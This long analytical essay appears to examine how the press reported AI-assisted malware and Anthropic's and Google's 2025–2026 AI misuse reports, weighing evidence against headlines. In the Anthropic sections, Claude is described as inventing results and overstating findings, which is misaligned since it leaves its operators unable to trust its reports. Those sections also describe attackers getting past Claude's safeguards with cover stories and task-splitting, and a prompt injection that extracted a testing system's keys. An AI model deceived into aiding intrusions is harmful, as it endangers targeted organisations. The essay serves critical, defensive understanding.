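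The Hacker News isn't to blame for every late repetition. In October, SINTEF's *When AI Turns Against Us* (2025), a blog post from a Norwegian research institute, still introduced PromptLock as an example of AI "being weaponized", but it cited ESET. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) handled the case better in its public list of AI incidents. Its entry, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), classifies PromptLock as a hazard, something that could plausibly lead to harm, because no harm had occurred.

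### WormGPT

The Hacker News had covered AI tools for criminals two years earlier, on even thinner evidence. Citing the vendor SlashNext, The Hacker News' *WormGPT* (2023) reported that someone was advertising a chatbot on underground forums as a way to write convincing scam emails. The full headline says the tool "Allows Cybercriminals to Launch Sophisticated Cyber Attacks", but the opening says only that the seller advertised it for that purpose. The seller wanted customers and SlashNext had protection to sell, so both had reasons to make WormGPT sound powerful. A repost, The Hacker News' *New AI Tool Allows Cybercriminals to Launch Sophisticated Cyber Attacks* (2023), has the house byline "THN", so the story can't be credited to Lakshmanan.

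Google reported in November 2025 that criminals were still developing AI tools and selling them on underground forums. Sales are evidence of demand, but they don't show that the tools work better than an ordinary model. Criminals may not need a special product. Cleafy, an Italian security company, argues in *NFC relay goes local* that freely available models without safety controls, together with leaked malware code, are making it easier to build malware. NYU's experiment also suggests that ordinary models may be enough, since its models wrote most of the harmful scripts despite their safety training.

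### PROMPTFLUX and malware with real targets

Google's report also described PROMPTFLUX, a malicious script that prompts Google's Gemini model for new versions of its own code so that antivirus products won't recognise it. In its headline, as reproduced in the news digest *2025-11-06 AI创业新闻* (2025), The Hacker News said that the malware uses Gemini "to Rewrite Its Code Hourly", but the article is much more cautious. One version contained a prompt for hourly rewriting, but Google found that the malware's developer had switched off the self-modification function. PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and had no means of breaking into a victim's computer.

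Google inferred the malware author's intentions from the disabled function and a log of the model's replies. These are reasonable evidence of what the author wanted to build, but the headline describes the capability as something the malware had already used.

Further down, the same story describes a more serious case, in which the Russian state hacking group APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL in attacks on Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL queried an open model for commands to run and, unlike PromptLock and PROMPTFLUX, had real targets. The story also labels PromptLock a proof of concept, so the September correction had carried over into later coverage.

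*Hackers Begin Using LLM Models to Develop “Intelligent Malware”*, from Thailand's computer emergency team ThaiCERT, similarly says that many of these programs are prototypes but that some have appeared in real activity. One of those is QUIETVAULT, which uses AI to help find and steal sensitive data. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* quotes Google's phrase "a new operational phase of AI abuse". PROMPTSTEAL is much better evidence for that claim than PROMPTFLUX.

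In February 2026, ESET announced another find, PromptSpy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android Malware Hijacks Google Gemini to Stay Hidden* (2026) describes how the malware uses Gemini to stay on a phone. According to ESET's explanation, reposted by RedGem, the malware sends the model a snapshot of the screen and receives instructions on what to tap, so it can work on different phones and layouts. ESET again worked from samples on VirusTotal. An upload alone doesn't establish who uploaded the samples or whether anyone had been infected, so after PromptLock, reporters had good reason to ask about both.

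### Bazuka and models that sort victims

By late 2026 several new Android programs were using AI more modestly, to help criminals sort through what they had stolen. The Hacker News reported on one of them, Bazuka, on 20 November. ThreatFabric, a Dutch mobile security company, had found it in late October while investigating other banking malware. Bazuka has 23 modules for tasks such as recording keystrokes and intercepting text messages. It can also display a screenshot of the home screen to hide what is happening underneath. A language model helps its operators manage large numbers of victims.

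The Hacker News put the fake screen in the headline and called the use of AI "perhaps not-so-surprising". That emphasis was sensible, since the fake screen was the new feature. Velasco (2026), in *Bazuka Malware Blasts Android With Fake Screens And AI Victim Hit List*, gave the AI model and the fake screen equal prominence.

The evidence of real use is limited. CyberSec24's *Bazuka Android Malware Can Hide While Stealing Logins* (2026), which summarises The Hacker News, describes one installer the researchers observed, which posed as an adult version of TikTok. This shows an intention to deceive people, but not how many installed it. Velasco also describes a slimmed-down version designed to get past Google's app store checks. Wedelek (2026), in *Bazuka*, reports no evidence that the malware had spread through the store.

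The evidence for RatHat, which The Hacker News covered in September, is stronger. Cleafy traced nearly 100 deployments of the web console that criminals use to control infected phones. In the latest version, Gemini reads the stolen text messages and estimates how much money each victim has in the bank, and the console ranks the phones by that estimate. Cleafy found no sample that used the model to move money, and described Gemini's role as "deciding which victims are worth an operator's time".

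Other security reporting describes similar uses. *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that ArcticRAT's operators use xAI's Grok to pick out security codes in stolen messages. *Godfather Tech Android Malware* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a fraud toolkit that can impersonate 182 banks and use stolen texts to profile victims. These jobs suit a model well because a mistake, such as a wrong guess about someone's bank balance, wastes only a few minutes of the criminal's time. A mistake in ransomware's encryption code can make the files unrecoverable, so the attacker can't restore them in exchange for a ransom.

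### Evidence that AI wrote the code

Malware can use a model without having been written by one. ESET blurred this distinction in the title of its interview with Cherepanov, *The first known AI-written ransomware*. NYU's researchers built PromptLock, and the model wrote the scripts that PromptLock ran. The evidence that the model wrote them is unusually good, because the program contains the prompts and the team recorded the model's replies. PROMPTFLUX also contains its prompts, but they don't show whether a person or a model wrote the original script. Bazuka's use of a model to manage victims isn't evidence of who wrote its code either.

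When a model may have written malware in advance, analysts usually have only the style of the code as evidence, as CrowdStrike did with PhantomRaven. ESET's *New NGate variant hides in a trojanized NFC payment app* concerns criminals who altered an Android payment app to steal card data. ESET wrote that the added code "appears to have been AI-generated". CSO Online's *NFC tap-to-pay gets tapped by hackers* (2026) quotes ESET's explanation that the program's logs contained emoji of the kind that AI-generated text often includes. The emoji are a fair clue, but people use them too, and programmers copy code from one another.

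Cleafy said the traits of two other families of card-stealing malware were "consistent with generative AI tooling". This is a weaker claim than ESET's "most probably", because a human programmer could also have produced those traits.

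## Anthropic's misuse reports and the reporting of state and criminal hackers

Anthropic has published several threat reports on hackers who misuse its Claude models, drawing on its records of what customers asked for and what the models did. These records are better evidence than malware alone, because analysts who find a piece of malware usually have to infer whether a model wrote it. The Hacker News covered two of the most detailed reports, in November 2025 and September 2026.

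### The November 2025 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

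The group had built a framework that connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. To get past Claude's safety training, the operators told it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The framework also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, much as PromptLock's makers did.

A person began each attack by choosing the target. Claude then mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses. In one example, it found a server-side request forgery flaw, wrote an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and tested it. A person reviewed the results and approved the attack, and Claude used the exploit to get in. Claude worked on this for one to four hours, and the person for two to ten minutes.

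Once inside, Claude collected passwords and tried them on other systems. In a second example, it spent two to six hours copying a database, creating a hidden account for later use and sorting the data by its value to a spy. A person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the work and deciding what to take. Claude kept notes throughout so that another operator could take over.

The Hacker News published *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* on 14 November 2025. Its feed entry credits only the publication, so it is unclear whether Lakshmanan wrote it. "Automated" fairly describes what Anthropic reported, but the headline omits that most of the attacks failed. One site republished the entry with an automated summary stating that the AI carried out attacks autonomously. The summary omits the human approvals and the low number of successes.

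### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

The best-known figure in the report is Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work independently. Anthropic applied the figure to "tactical operations" in one passage and to "all tactical work" in another, and called the human share 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort". It said the estimate came from the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not define a unit or show a calculation.

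The figure doesn't seem to be a share of time, since people account for roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the hours in the two examples above (pairing the low estimates with each other and the high estimates with each other). It isn't a success rate either, and it probably leaves out the work of building the framework. The requests came too fast, at times several per second, for a person to have typed each command, but their speed isn't evidence of how good Claude's decisions were.

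Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

Outside researchers raised doubts as soon as the report came out. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, objected that the techniques were not new. He also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and domain names, that other companies can look for in their own records. The report also names no victims and gives no reasons for blaming the Chinese state.

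There is still a good case for taking the report seriously, because Anthropic could see the operators' instructions and Claude's actions directly. Much of what it disclosed was also embarrassing, since hackers had fooled Claude with a simple cover story and Claude had then invented results. But Anthropic ends the report by arguing that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", which is a sales argument as well as a policy one. The overall account of a heavily automated campaign is credible, but the percentage is much less useful because nobody outside Anthropic can work out what it measures.

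### Lakshmanan's story on the September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The 154-page report deals with hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Hacker News published *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) under Lakshmanan's byline on 11 September.

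Lakshmanan linked to the report and stayed close to its wording, but he dropped important qualifiers about state involvement. Anthropic's list of culprits begins with "suspected state-sponsored groups". His list has the same five entries in the same order, but without "suspected". He also called the group behind the main espionage case a "Russian state-sponsored threat actor", where Anthropic wrote that the group's methods and targets were "consistent with" Russian state espionage. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) kept the qualifier, describing a "suspected Russia-linked" campaign.

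Most of the story is a list of cases. The first concerns a French-speaking criminal whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. The criminal used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside by mistake. The search used TruffleHog, an existing scanning tool, and the servers sent the working keys to a Telegram group.

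The Hacker News reported this accurately, but the 1.8 million figure counts apps searched, not victims or stolen keys. Once the software is written, a search like this can run without a language model, and Anthropic's description doesn't specify which parts Claude wrote or ran. According to Anthropic, these keys and stolen GitHub access tokens enabled most of the criminal's confirmed breaches.

Lakshmanan also listed a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Hunan province, that targeted about 50 organisations around the world. Two of its members were undergraduates. "Targeted", which is also Anthropic's word, covers much more than successful break-ins. Anthropic described three successes, in which the group stole student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic also wrote that the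 group's hands-on intrusions were "exclusively" in China, which is hard to reconcile with the theft in Southeast Asia unless an automated workflow took the records.

The same group used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and network devices. An agent converted a device's software back into readable code, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote an exploit, and tested and revised it on a copy in the group's laboratory until it worked. Lakshmanan wrote that the programme was meant to produce "working exploits for previously unknown vulnerabilities", and Anthropic found working exploits. But Anthropic called the dozen or more discoveries that one workflow made in a month "possible" zero-days, so the number of real ones is uncertain.

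The list also includes a Russian-speaking criminal who used prompt injection on an AI company's automated testing system and made it reveal the keys it held. Some of these gave access to other companies' models. The criminal then tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach that model failed, as Lakshmanan reported. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 30 companies the criminal got into. It did give figures for a French-speaking activist who attacked political parties and media organisations and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

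Lakshmanan quoted Anthropic as saying that the attackers used groups of agents for "reconnaissance, exploitation, and data exfiltration". The quotation ends just before Anthropic's explanation that people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Later in the report, Anthropic adds that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Greater autonomy makes attacks cheaper and faster, but doesn't necessarily make each one more harmful.

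CyberScoop opened its story with a different theme, which it attributed to Anthropic, that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. Anthropic's evidence for this is mixed. The activist ran a campaign that would once have needed a team. But the activist had also built a custom scanner for stolen keys, and one of the Chinese-speaking students had interned at a security company. These people already had some skill, so the cases don't show what a complete beginner could do.

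### How common the misuse is

In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, an article for the security news site The Record, Martin (2026) pointed out that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for the report and warned that they "aren't typical misuse", so they are poor evidence of how often criminals use Claude or whether the problem is growing.

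Anthropic gave a partial figure in June 2026, when it published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. The figure leaves out everyone Anthropic missed, and one person can hold several accounts. The analysis also overlaps with only the first four months covered by the September report.

Martin was otherwise positive. He wrote that security experts had largely applauded the report, and that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, had included indicators of compromise. Their absence had been one of the main complaints about the November 2025 report.

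### Google and the "first fully automated" attack

For its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group examined a server that hackers had left exposed. The server held data stolen from victims and a system that Google named exploit_agent.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explained how the system works. Several AI agents watch widely used software for security updates and compare the code before and after each one to find what the developers fixed. The agents then write an exploit for the old version and automatically use it on computers still running that version.

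Otto opens his CyberScoop article by describing an attack run by AI "end-to-end", with no human involved "at any stage of the intrusion". But he quotes Google as saying only that hackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which are two stages of an attack. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and exploring a victim's network, which the quote doesn't cover. People also had to set the system up. One of its files had instructions in Russian for entering the keys for the AI models.

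However, Google encouraged the broader reading. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, quoted a company statement that this era "has arrived". Other headlines were closer to the finding. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, named the one task that the system had automated. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, did much the same and specified that the attacks were real.

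The Hacker News had written about autonomy in similar terms two months earlier. Its *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) makes the agents the subject of the headline, as if they had acted on their own initiative. The story's one-line description is better, because it says a "financially motivated actor" used the agents. The case closely matches one in Google's September report. ITPro explained that the attacker in that case first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions. The agents did the rest in less than six hours. The campaign was highly automated, and the AI even helped to plan it, but a person started it and gave the agents their instructions. The Hacker News' headline claims less than CyberScoop's "first fully automated", since it describes one result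 and doesn't call it a first.

Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had broken into. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were mostly going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". Installing updates quickly is therefore still a good defence, though companies have less time to do it.

Automated exploits also often fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reported that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. Claude's invented passwords were an earlier example of the same problem. However, an attacker who can test thousands of exploits automatically can tolerate many failures.

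### Evidence that only the AI company holds

Reporters cannot see the conversations behind Anthropic's reports. Anthropic has good reasons to keep them private, since they contain victims' data and methods that other criminals could copy. But the company also decides which cases to publish and how to describe them, and it benefits if readers see it as vigilant and its models as powerful. In the September report, Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that Mythos had strong safeguards. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the safeguards worked or the hackers went undetected. Google has a commercial interest too, and its report appears on a page that offers a demonstration of its threat intelligence product.

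Reporters also have little time. Lakshmanan's story came out a day after a 154-page report, in a busy week. The Hacker News's front page on 28 November 2026 carried news from the previous two days about a password manager, suspected Vietnamese spies and a malicious app in Microsoft's store. The spying story relied on the security company SOCRadar, and the app story on another, eSentire. At this pace a reporter can compare a company's claims with that company's evidence and ask an outside expert, but can't repeat the investigation.

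Other organisations can check parts of Anthropic's reports. The Russian hackers in its September report had taken over hotel Wi-Fi systems and sent guests to servers that delivered malware. Microsoft had described the same method in July, so Anthropic isn't the only source for the hacking itself. Anthropic and Google both found attackers using PentAGI, a free tool that runs groups of hacking agents. This supports Anthropic's claim that the methods of the November 2025 campaign had spread.

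Outside evidence tends to confirm an attack but not the role of AI, for which readers must rely on the company that reported it. Potential victims can check their own records for indicators of compromise. A company that finds one of the listed addresses has good reason to suspect an attack, but it can't tell from the address whether Claude took part. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes a similar case. The American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited the MONAI Label flaw, but the claim that AI agents did it came from Amazon.

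David Agranovich, who works on security at Google and once led Meta's team against such threats, worried about a different effect of the coverage. Martin quoted his prediction that some news stories would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew of the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated it. If companies get only bad publicity for such reports, he argued, they will stop publishing them. Agranovich works for another AI company, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Anthropic could have kept quiet about most of these cases. Lakshmanan's headline, "Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims", is close to what Agranovich had in mind, though the article itself opens with "Anthropic has warned", which identifies the company as the source.
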